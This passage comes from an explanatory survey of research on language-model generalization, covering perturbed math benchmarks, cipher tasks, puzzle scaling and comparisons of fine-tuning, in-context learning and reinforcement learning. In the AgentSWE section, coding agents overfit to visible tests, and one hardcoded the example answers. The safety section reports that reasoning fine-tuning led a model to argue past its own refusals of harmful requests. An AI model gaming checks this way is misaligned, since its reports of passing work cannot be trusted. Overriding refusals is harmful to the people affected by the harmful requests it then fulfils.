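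$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2\gamma + u_t$$

where $V$ is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, $u_t$ is the easiness of template $t$, and $\gamma$ measures how large the numbers in the problem are. It adds up their base-10 logarithms (and is then centered on its average), so a problem containing 44 and 58 has a value of $1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4$ before centering.

Without the $\gamma$ term, the change from original to altered problems was significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for half of those eight models. For five of the eight, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, such as one that asks for a short Python program.

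Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection about larger numbers and found that two of their models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But doing one sum is easier than doing several in the middle of a word problem. The new analysis makes the third column poor evidence for a general claim about how language models reason, though it does not prove that the drops are zero, because a test with 100 templates can miss a small effect.

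*MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded high-school problems and tested 34 models. Smaller models lost 9% to 11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

### Five small kiwis

Chance cannot explain the drop in the last column of the table. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The drop largely remained when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, although some weaker models improved.

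*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many such clauses are ambiguous. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed. It accepted a clause about a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the problem. It rejected one saying that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the points total.

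With all 945 clauses, accuracy again fell sharply for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With only the 117 clauses that passed, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

So ambiguity explains most of the drop in the replication. It may explain less of the original drop, because small kiwis should still be counted. In another of Apple's examples, o1-preview mistakenly took 10% off today's prices because the problem mentioned that prices were lower last year. The filter may also have removed clauses that were difficult but not ambiguous. When Claude Opus judged the same clauses, it kept about three times as many as GPT-5.5, but the drop was again indistinguishable from zero.

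Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models use every number in a problem because their training problems contain only relevant information. They doubted that fine-tuning on problems with distractions would help. But in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues generated problems with a controlled amount of irrelevant material and found that training on strong distractors improved results both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. This suggests that the training data is at least part of the cause.

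### Probable and improbable answers

GSM-Symbolic looked for a drop in accuracy and then proposed an explanation. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started with how models are trained. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, so they predicted that models would do worse whenever the right answer is unlikely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

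One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. The prediction follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong decoding, so the second would not matter. If it knew the cipher imperfectly, the first factor might favor the correct decoding over a wrong one by only 10 to 1. If the wrong decoding were also 100 times as common in ordinary text, the product would favor it by 10 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave somewhat as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

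To test this, they took sentences from a news site and made improbable versions by replacing some of the words and shuffling them, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They also compared common and rare versions of the same task.

| GPT-4's task | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probable or improbable answer | 51% or 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable or improbable answer | 97% or 53% |
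| Encode in rot-13 | Probable or improbable input | 21% or 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant | 42% or 23% |

GPT-4's errors were often fluent. Asked to decode a message in a rare cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave a wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

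McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that models cannot do them. They therefore used plain prompts, although more elaborate ones would have raised the scores.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tests to o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model did much better on rare versions of tasks, and on the original datasets the gap between common and rare versions nearly closed. The gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the same letter. The answer's probability also still affected accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

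The length of the chain of thought gave a second measure of difficulty. On the acronym task, o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar bias toward probable text in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. In a single trial with a shift of 3, the model decoded a message correctly but kept questioning the result because it "does not make sense in English". It failed to encode a message, a task in which the correct answer is always improbable text.

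These scores are from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger models have followed. The prediction has held up better than the scores, since it was also right about a model trained specifically to reason. This is one of the clearer cases in which researchers predicted a language model's weakness from its training before they measured it. AISI says most explanations fail to predict weaknesses in this way.

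### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which altered the size of a problem instead of its wording. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

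Models without a long chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Putting the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. He made two main objections. First, the models had to write out every move, and the longest solutions do not fit within the output limit. Models that could write a short program to produce the moves did well with 15 disks. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Pairs of people must cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together, which is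 impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The study had counted every answer to the unsolvable puzzles as a failure.

The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it concerns. The first depends on the size of the tower. If a move takes about 10 tokens to write:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no error at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
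| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

The models could use about 64,000 tokens, which is too few to write out a solution for 15 disks but enough for 10, and they were already failing at 10. The last column shows errors compounding, as in the tests of length generalization on multiplication, so a score can collapse without any sudden loss of ability.

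A second follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), left out the impossible river crossings, and models then solved versions with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve it in stages. So the test itself caused only part of the reported collapse.

### Two catalogues

With so many altered tests in circulation, researchers have tried to put them in order. Hupkes and colleagues built a taxonomy known as GenBench, which classifies experiments on generalization along five axes. Two experiments from earlier in this history would fit in roughly as follows:

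| Axis | SCAN's "jump" split | BERT on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whether networks generalize as people do | Whether a model has learned the task itself |
| Type of generalization | Compositional | Robustness |
| Type of shift | New inputs, same rule for the answers | New inputs, same rule for the answers |
| Source of the shift | All data generated by the researchers | Test data generated by the researchers |
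| Where the shift occurs | Between training and test | Between fine-tuning and test |

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies errors by the kind of reasoning and the kind of failure. The reasoning can be embodied (about the physical world), informal (everyday and social judgment) or formal (logic, mathematics and code). A failure is "fundamental" if it comes from the model's architecture or training and affects many tasks, a "limitation" if it affects one area, and a "robustness" failure if small changes to a question change the answer.

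GenBench's categories mostly describe what the experimenters did, so a reader can check them against a paper's methods. The taxonomy covers successful tests as well as failed ones, and it can reveal combinations that few people have tried. Song and colleagues collect only failures, so their survey shows how varied failures are, but not how common they are or what causes them. Yet their second axis mixes causes with symptoms. For example, they describe the tendency to be swayed by the order of information as a fundamental failure that shows up as a robustness failure. Calling it fundamental is a claim about its cause, which needs support from a controlled experiment.

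Entries in a catalogue also go out of date. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4 struggled with standard tests of inferring what another person believes. They also report that newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of these tests, though small changes to the questions still cause errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers identified many failures in isolation, and sometimes in older models, so it is unclear whether the failures persist.

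In mathematics, a claim about what AI systems can't do can become outdated within months. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey from June, cites a 2025 benchmark of Olympiad-level problems as evidence that "high-stakes mathematical reasoning remains far from solved". By the end of that autumn, AI systems had proved several of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics. A general entry such as "Language models can't decode improbable messages" may already be false when someone reads it, but an entry stays true if it gives the result for a named model and year, such as "GPT-4 decoded 13% of improbable messages in 2023".

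### Sutskever's comparison with people

Many of these studies compare models with people only in passing. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made the comparison directly in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "super obvious".

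Sutskever was also puzzled that models do so well on difficult tests but have had so little economic effect. A model may fix one bug in a program, introduce a second, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever offered two possible explanations for this gap:

1. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, so that they fail at basic things.
2. Companies have to choose what to train on in reinforcement learning, and may take their ideas from the tests they want to do well on. If the models also generalize poorly, they will do better on the tests than in real work.

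Sutskever illustrates the second explanation with an analogy to two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

Patel divided the claim into two questions: why models need so much more data than people, and why it is so hard to teach them without an automatic score. One possible answer to the first is that evolution has already given people much of what they need. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision and movement but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. If people still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, they may have a better way of learning than models do.

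Sutskever argued from everyday observation and gave no measurements. The part of his argument about data has the most support. For instance, only networks trained on billions of pictures came close to people at recognizing broken outlines. Results are more mixed when people and networks are given the same test items. People also made many mistakes on Lake and Baroni's queries and on the HANS sentences, though their mistakes on HANS were different from BERT's.

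Whether a model uses extended reasoning also affects how it compares with people. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) gave people and models the same game, in which players try out buttons for up to 15 rounds and then say which one is biased. With extended reasoning, all eight model configurations clearly improved as they gathered more evidence, by 40 points on average. Without it, only one did. Testing models only without extended reasoning would have suggested that most of them can hardly learn from evidence in this game.

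### Proofs and poor judgment

The mathematical results of 2026 are the most obvious objection to Sutskever's claim. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. No model could have copied such a construction from its training data, so models can go well beyond the solutions they were trained on.

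But Sutskever's claim is about how much practice models need to learn a skill and how reliably they then perform it, and a proof is little evidence of either. Mathematics also suits large-scale search, because a computer can check a proof. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science (September 2026). If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. An engineer who asks for one working program gets a single attempt and may have no way to check it completely. The proofs are strong evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have seen, but models that can produce them may still be unreliable in ordinary work.

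Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested something closer to ordinary work by asking coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For each of ten such tasks, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases on which it could test its program and get a score. The researchers then ran the finished program on six hidden cases.

Five coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each attempted all ten tasks, for 50 runs in total. The average score on the hidden cases was 11.2 out of 100. In 11 runs, the final program scored at least 90 on the examples, but these programs averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of the 11 had the answers to its two examples written into its code.

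The hidden cases also tested requirements stated in the instructions but not covered by the examples, so part of this gap comes from a distribution shift. In another group of tasks, the coding agents had to improve an existing program, and the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. Scores rose by 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the hidden ones, which is ordinary overfitting. On one of these tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used keywords to match each request to instructions written for the visible categories. Its program gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

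The overfitting here was in a program that a model wrote, not in the model's own weights. The result is therefore better evidence of how coding agents work when they have a score to raise than of how networks learn from data. It resembles Sutskever's second explanation, with the coding agent in place of the company that trains for the test.

Overfitting was not the only problem. In the ten building tasks, more than half of the hidden test runs that the researchers traced failed outright, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the ten programs with more time per case and stricter instructions, the averages were 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases, still a wide gap but much narrower than the one between 90 and 9.9. Results also varied between attempts. In a separate series, GPT-5.6 Sol made the same change to a tutoring program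 three times, and the resulting versions scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

Wang and colleagues did not give the tasks to human engineers, so there is no human score to compare with these.

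## In-context learning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can give a language model the same material in the prompt, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or through reinforcement learning (RL), and compare the results.

Such comparisons easily become unfair. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, set three conditions for comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning:

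1. The task is precisely defined and new to the model.
2. Both methods get the same examples, and each gets its own best settings.
3. The score means the same thing for both.

They say earlier studies got conflicting results because they didn't meet these conditions. Some studies gave in-context learning and fine-tuning different numbers of examples or models of different sizes, and one fine-tuned for only one pass through the data. Compute is harder to equalize, because fine-tuning needs a lot of it during training, while in-context learning needs a lot every time someone uses the model.

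RL adds another difficulty because it can train a model on the same problems as SFT but give it very different information about them.

### Facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in their controlled study. They either fine-tuned it on a dataset for 200 to 1,000 steps or put the dataset in its prompt. They scored each question by checking which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability, without including the options in the prompt.

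The difference was largest on the invented celebrities from the original reversal curse experiment. With the dataset in the prompt, the model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it answered almost none correctly, although guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce in training, regardless of the question.

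In-context learning had a smaller but still noticeable advantage on the comparisons that used invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each of these 100 comparisons appeared in ten training examples with different opening phrases.

Another dataset tested simple logic. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to work out that all troff are yomp. The wrong options reversed the statement or replaced "all" with "some" or "no". Fine-tuning did better than chance, but in-context learning did much better. Fine-tuning may have beaten chance through word association, since a model that has often seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may find "All X include Z" more probable without any reasoning. Association gives the wrong answer for most forms of argument.

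The largest dataset copied the structure of real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The researchers spread the facts over 2,200 short documents and tested four things:

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A training fact in new words but the same order | In-context learning somewhat better |
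| Reversal | From "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | In-context learning clearly better |
| Combining two facts | Gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | In-context learning clearly better |
| Held-out category | The same kind of inference, when training says only which larger category gruds belong to | Hard for both |

Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on the reversals in this dataset, possibly because other facts support the same answer. If a model learns that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, it can connect eagles with birds through wings as well. Held-out categories have no such facts, and putting the documents in the prompt helped very little with them. So some of the success on the other tests may have come from supporting facts rather than from the inference itself.

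The researchers then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a language model to reword and reverse each training sentence, and to draw conclusions by linking each document to all the others. After they added these inferences to the training data, the fine-tuned model did much better, and in many cases better than in-context learning. The network could therefore store the reversed facts, but ordinary fine-tuning had not derived them from the original sentences, so they had to be generated separately and added to the training data.

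A preliminary experiment tested how well a model generalizes rules instead of facts. The model learned an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, somewhat like taking a derivative, and was then tested on combinations of rules that were missing from its examples. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples.

### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) connects these results to research on rats and argues that AI systems mostly lack what psychologists call latent learning, the ability to learn things that are of no use at the time. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett found that rats could learn about a maze in this way. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes, but if it returns to the maze hungry, it goes straight to the food.

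Suppose a model trains on a text $x$ ("Plato taught Aristotle"), a question $t$ about it ("Who did Plato teach?"), and the answer $f(x,t)$. The model may have learned from other texts how to answer a different kind of question, $t'$ ("Who taught Aristotle?"), and it would give the right answer, $f(x,t')$, if $x$ were in its prompt. The claim is that training on $t$ does not in general store the answer to $t'$. If so, the reversal curse is one case of a wider failure, which also includes failing to combine facts from separate documents, to use facts learned in one language to answer in another, and to find a new target in a maze the model has already explored.

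The proposed remedy is to keep the original experiences and retrieve them when needed, as the hippocampus seems to do in animals. In a language model, this means searching a store of documents and putting the relevant ones in the prompt. Adding inferences to the training data also helps, but unlike retrieval, it requires someone to decide in advance which questions will matter.

Lampinen and colleagues report that retrieval improved generalization on many of these problems. But they used an "oracle", meaning the experimenters supplied the relevant documents, so the results show that a model can use the right document once it is provided and don't show whether the model could find it. The models also had to learn how to use retrieved text, and it was important for this that some training examples could be solved with information from earlier in the same example.

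The account has exceptions, and its proponents cite experiments in which models applied facts from one training document to questions about another, although accuracy was usually low.

### Learning an artificial grammar

Fine-tuning does better when the task is to learn a general pattern from many examples. Ghosh and colleagues taught language models artificial grammars that generate strings of symbols. In one grammar, rules such as "an 8 is always followed by a 7" produce typical building blocks like 6 5 3 1 8 7. The models got up to 1,024 example strings and no instructions.

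The researchers tested each model by changing one symbol in a correct string so that the string broke the grammar, for instance by turning 8 7 into 8 9. They measured how well the model's loss separated correct strings from broken ones, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not compare the losses of fine-tuned and prompted models directly, because the two differ in both weights and input, and a lower loss need not mean that a model has learned the grammar better.

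The researchers tested 18 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights. With enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning. Scores for in-context learning varied much more. With at most 32 examples, the limit of what some models could fit in their prompts, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. In-context learning did worst when the researchers kept the grammar but switched to tokens that are rare in pretraining text, which affected fine-tuning less.

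Fine-tuning lost its advantage under distribution shift. The researchers changed one to five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the new versions. Both methods performed about equally, and did well only when one rule had changed.

These results are compatible with the controlled study because the two tests require different things. Every example follows the same grammar, so hundreds of gradient updates can all strengthen one pattern, whereas a fact about Aristotle may appear in only one form when the question requires another. The models also differed, since none of the 18 was as large as the leading systems, and in-context learning may improve with size. Fine-tuning did generalize better than in-context learning out of distribution on MNLI, the set of sentence pairs used to train BERT, but Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the models had already seen some of that data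 in pretraining.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In one task, a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A king, a 7, a 4 and a 3 add up to 24 under the first rule but to 27 under the second, so a memorized solution fails. Models trained with RL did better under the new rule than models trained with SFT. Other researchers soon reported a similar contrast for models trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects.

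In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues replied in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT's generalization depends on how long the model trains, on what data, and how capable it was beforehand. Chu and colleagues had not trained on long chains of thought, and some later studies used only short training runs.

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had only been pretrained, on 20,480 mathematics problems. The problems came with long worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer. After one pass through the data, the model's score on MATH500, a mathematics test, rose from 77.8% to 90.5%, but its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3%, which is the usual pattern.

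Then they trained for eight passes, or 640 steps. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Test | Before training | Step 20 | Step 80 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
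| Tokens per science answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

Every score in the table fell at first and later rose above its starting point. A researcher would conclude from the scores at step 20 that training on mathematics had badly damaged the model's programming ability, but from those at step 640 that it had helped.

The last row suggests that during the fall, the model quickly learns to write at length, like its training examples, before it learns to reason usefully at that length. At step 40, it worked on a geometry problem until it ran out of tokens, and repeatedly wrote that it was stuck but did not switch to a simpler method. At step 640, it made a mistake on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it. The model had not trained enough before it generalized, whereas a network that groks fits its training data long before it generalizes.

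Training repeatedly on a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. The model scored 59.9% on the science test after seeing 2,500 examples eight times each, and 46.8% after seeing 20,000 examples once, with 640 training steps in both runs. Overfitting appeared mainly when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes. Scores then fell in most subjects, including mathematics.

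### Data, model strength and safety

The choice of training data could reverse the result. The next table compares results after 640 steps of training on four sets of about 20,000 examples, with one run per set. The first three sets use the same mathematics problems.

| Training set | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
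| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

Training on the human-written solutions lowered all three scores. Many earlier studies had used these solutions, so the problems attributed to SFT in those studies may have come from the data.

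The game in the last row is Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. It involves almost no knowledge that would help with programming, so the transfer more likely comes from a way of working, such as trying something, checking it and going back.

This kind of transfer also needs a capable model. After training on the full mathematics solutions, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500. On one problem, it wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Size alone isn't enough. InternLM2.5, which has 20 billion weights but started with lower mathematics scores than Qwen3-14B, gained less than a point on MATH500 from the Countdown examples.

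The same training made Qwen3-14B less safe. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4.1 judged that the model had complied completely. The share of successful attacks rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. After training on the same solutions without the reasoning, it was 23.3%, which suggests that the reasoning caused the increase, not the mathematics. The model often began with a warning, then reasoned that the request was for educational purposes, and went on to answer. A search for such phrases found this pattern in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% after. The persistence that is useful on a geometry problem here helped the model override its own tendency to refuse harmful requests.

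Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The method compares the reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the two successes get $A_i = 1.73$ and the failures get $-0.58$. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

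After training on the same mathematics problems for the same number of updates, SFT scored higher than GRPO in mathematics (95.1% against 86.6%), programming (55.1% against 44.0%) and science (63.3% against 51.2%). Ren and colleagues rightly don't conclude that SFT is the better method, because the SFT model could imitate correct solutions from a larger model, while the GRPO model could learn only from its own attempts. But the results do contradict the general claim that SFT memorizes, since SFT on mathematics improved programming and science more than GRPO did.

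### One problem at five distances

Most studies of this dispute compare one in-distribution score with one out-of-distribution score. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured how far learning spreads from each training problem. They chose 64 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces that the model Qwen3-4B-Thinking could solve sometimes but not reliably. Then they tested it at five transfer distances:

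1. **Recall:** the training problem itself, with a solution in the programming language Python.
2. **New language:** the same problem, but the solution must be in C++.
3. **New story:** a different description of the same task, with the same inputs and outputs.
4. **Same family:** a different problem from the same broad family, such as graph problems.
5. **Unrelated:** a recent problem with no deliberate connection to the training problem.

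One training problem is about a girl who has to cross a maze two cells wide while cells turn to lava and back. The version with a new story is about a maintenance trolley that has to reach its depot along two parallel railway lines while segments close and reopen. A program that solves one also solves the other. GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories, and Gemini-3-Pro checked each one by solving it from scratch and running the resulting program on the original problem's tests.

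Training usually improves recall and transfer together, so a method can look better at transfer just because it trained for longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved each model at intervals and compared SFT and RL at equal recall. The next table shows the share of attempts that passed all tests, with recall near 0.6 for the trained models. In-context learning involves no training, so its recall can't be matched this way and depends on the example in the prompt.

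| Method | Recall | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SFT | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL (GRPO) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| In-context, matching example | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| In-context, random example | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

(The paper's tables disagree slightly about the untrained model. Another gives it 22.5% and 19.0% at the last two distances.)

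Reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning at all four distances beyond recall. Supervised fine-tuning helped with C++ but hardly helped once the story changed. The new story hardly affected in-context learning, because the prompt contained a solution that still worked. When the example was only from the same family, the model did worse than with no example.

The success of in-context learning also depends on finding the right example. When a language model read all 64 training problems and picked the most relevant, it found the match for every new story. A standard text search found it only 47.5% of the time, and the score fell from 0.63 to 0.44. For problems from the same family, neither method ever found the problem the researchers had paired with the test item. Telling the model how the two problems were related helped at distances up to the new story. With that hint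 and an outline of the algorithm, its score on new stories rose from 64.4% to 80.1%, but neither helped at the last two distances. This limits retrieval as a remedy for the lack of latent learning, because in the hardest cases the useful experience does not look relevant.

The C++ test also gives evidence on whether RL prepares a model for new combinations better than SFT does. The model had to combine the solution it learned in Python during training with the C++ it already knew. On average during training, 17.6% of the SFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% of the RL model's. Imitating Python solutions seems to have interfered with the model's ability to write C++. The test is easier than SCAN's "jump" test in one respect, because the model already had long practice with C++.

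For the new stories, GPT-5.2 classified the failed attempts by cause. The table counts failures in which the model chose the wrong kind of algorithm.

| | Original problem | New story |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 116 | 177 |
| SFT | 62 | 172 |
| RL | 44 | 125 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model which algorithm to use when it saw the original wording, but almost none of this learning carried over to new wording.

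### How firm the result is

With 64 problems at each distance, the choice of problems alone can move a score by about five points. SFT's small losses at the last two distances could therefore be due to chance, but RL's lead of 13 or 14 points there probably is not.

That lead was less consistent in further experiments. When the researchers trained on 256 problems instead of 64, RL still did better on C++ and, by a smaller margin, on new stories, but all the methods' scores converged at the two far distances. They report the same convergence for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On problems the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, RL's advantage was again mostly at the near distances. The evidence that RL generalizes better than the other methods is therefore stronger for similar problems than for unrelated ones.

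Matching the models on recall also leaves a good deal unequal:

- **Information:** SFT trained on complete solutions with their reasoning. RL learned only whether each attempt passed.
- **Amount of training:** SFT reached a recall of 0.6 after 900 steps and RL after 170. But RL made eight attempts at each problem, and writing out attempts is expensive.
- **Size of the updates:** SFT's learning rate was 20 times as high.

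The recall score also doesn't measure memory alone, because a model can solve a training problem either by remembering the solution or by having become a better programmer. RL raised recall by 34 points, but it also raised the score on unrelated problems by 13 points, and remembering the training problems should help little there. SFT raised recall by 35 points and did not raise the score on unrelated problems. The two models therefore probably memorized different amounts, even though they scored equally on the training problems.

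In the middle of the table, RL gained only 9 points on new stories, less than it gained on unrelated problems. At this level of recall, general improvement could explain its whole advantage on new stories, without any transfer from the problem behind each story. On C++ it gained 30 points, so some of what it learned about the specific problems must have carried over. When RL training continued to a recall of 0.8, the gain on new stories rose to 20 points, compared with 15 on unrelated problems.

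### Why reinforcement learning transfers

One possible reason is that in RL the model learns from text it wrote itself. To separate the effect of the text's source from that of the training method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on three sets of solutions to the same problems. The first set contained the solutions that passed out of many attempts by the model, the second contained the reference solutions, and the third contained solutions from another model, GPT-OSS-20B.

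| At a recall near 0.6 | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, model's own solutions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| SFT, reference solutions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| SFT, GPT-OSS solutions | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| RL | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Training the model on its own solutions gave it most of RL's advantage at the far distances, although it was still imitating text. The order of the three sets matches how predictable each was. Their perplexities were 1.30, 2.51 and 4.29, or typical next-token probabilities of about 77%, 40% and 23%. Text to which a model already assigns high probability requires smaller weight changes, so training on it may disturb less of what the model could do before.

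On C++, training on the model's own solutions did no better than training on the reference solutions, so the source of the training text does not explain RL's advantage there. Failures to compile cannot be the main explanation either, because 6.8% of programs from the model trained on its own solutions failed to compile, and it still scored only 0.40. RL also trains on failed attempts, by making them less likely, which may explain part of the difference.

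Adding the key idea of the solution to each training problem sped up RL but reduced how far it generalized. The model reached a recall of 0.6 after 60 steps instead of 170. On C++ it did about as well as with ordinary RL, and on new stories it did slightly worse. At the last two distances, it scored 0.22 and 0.29, compared with 0.33 and 0.35 for ordinary RL. Finding the idea without help may be part of what makes the learning general.

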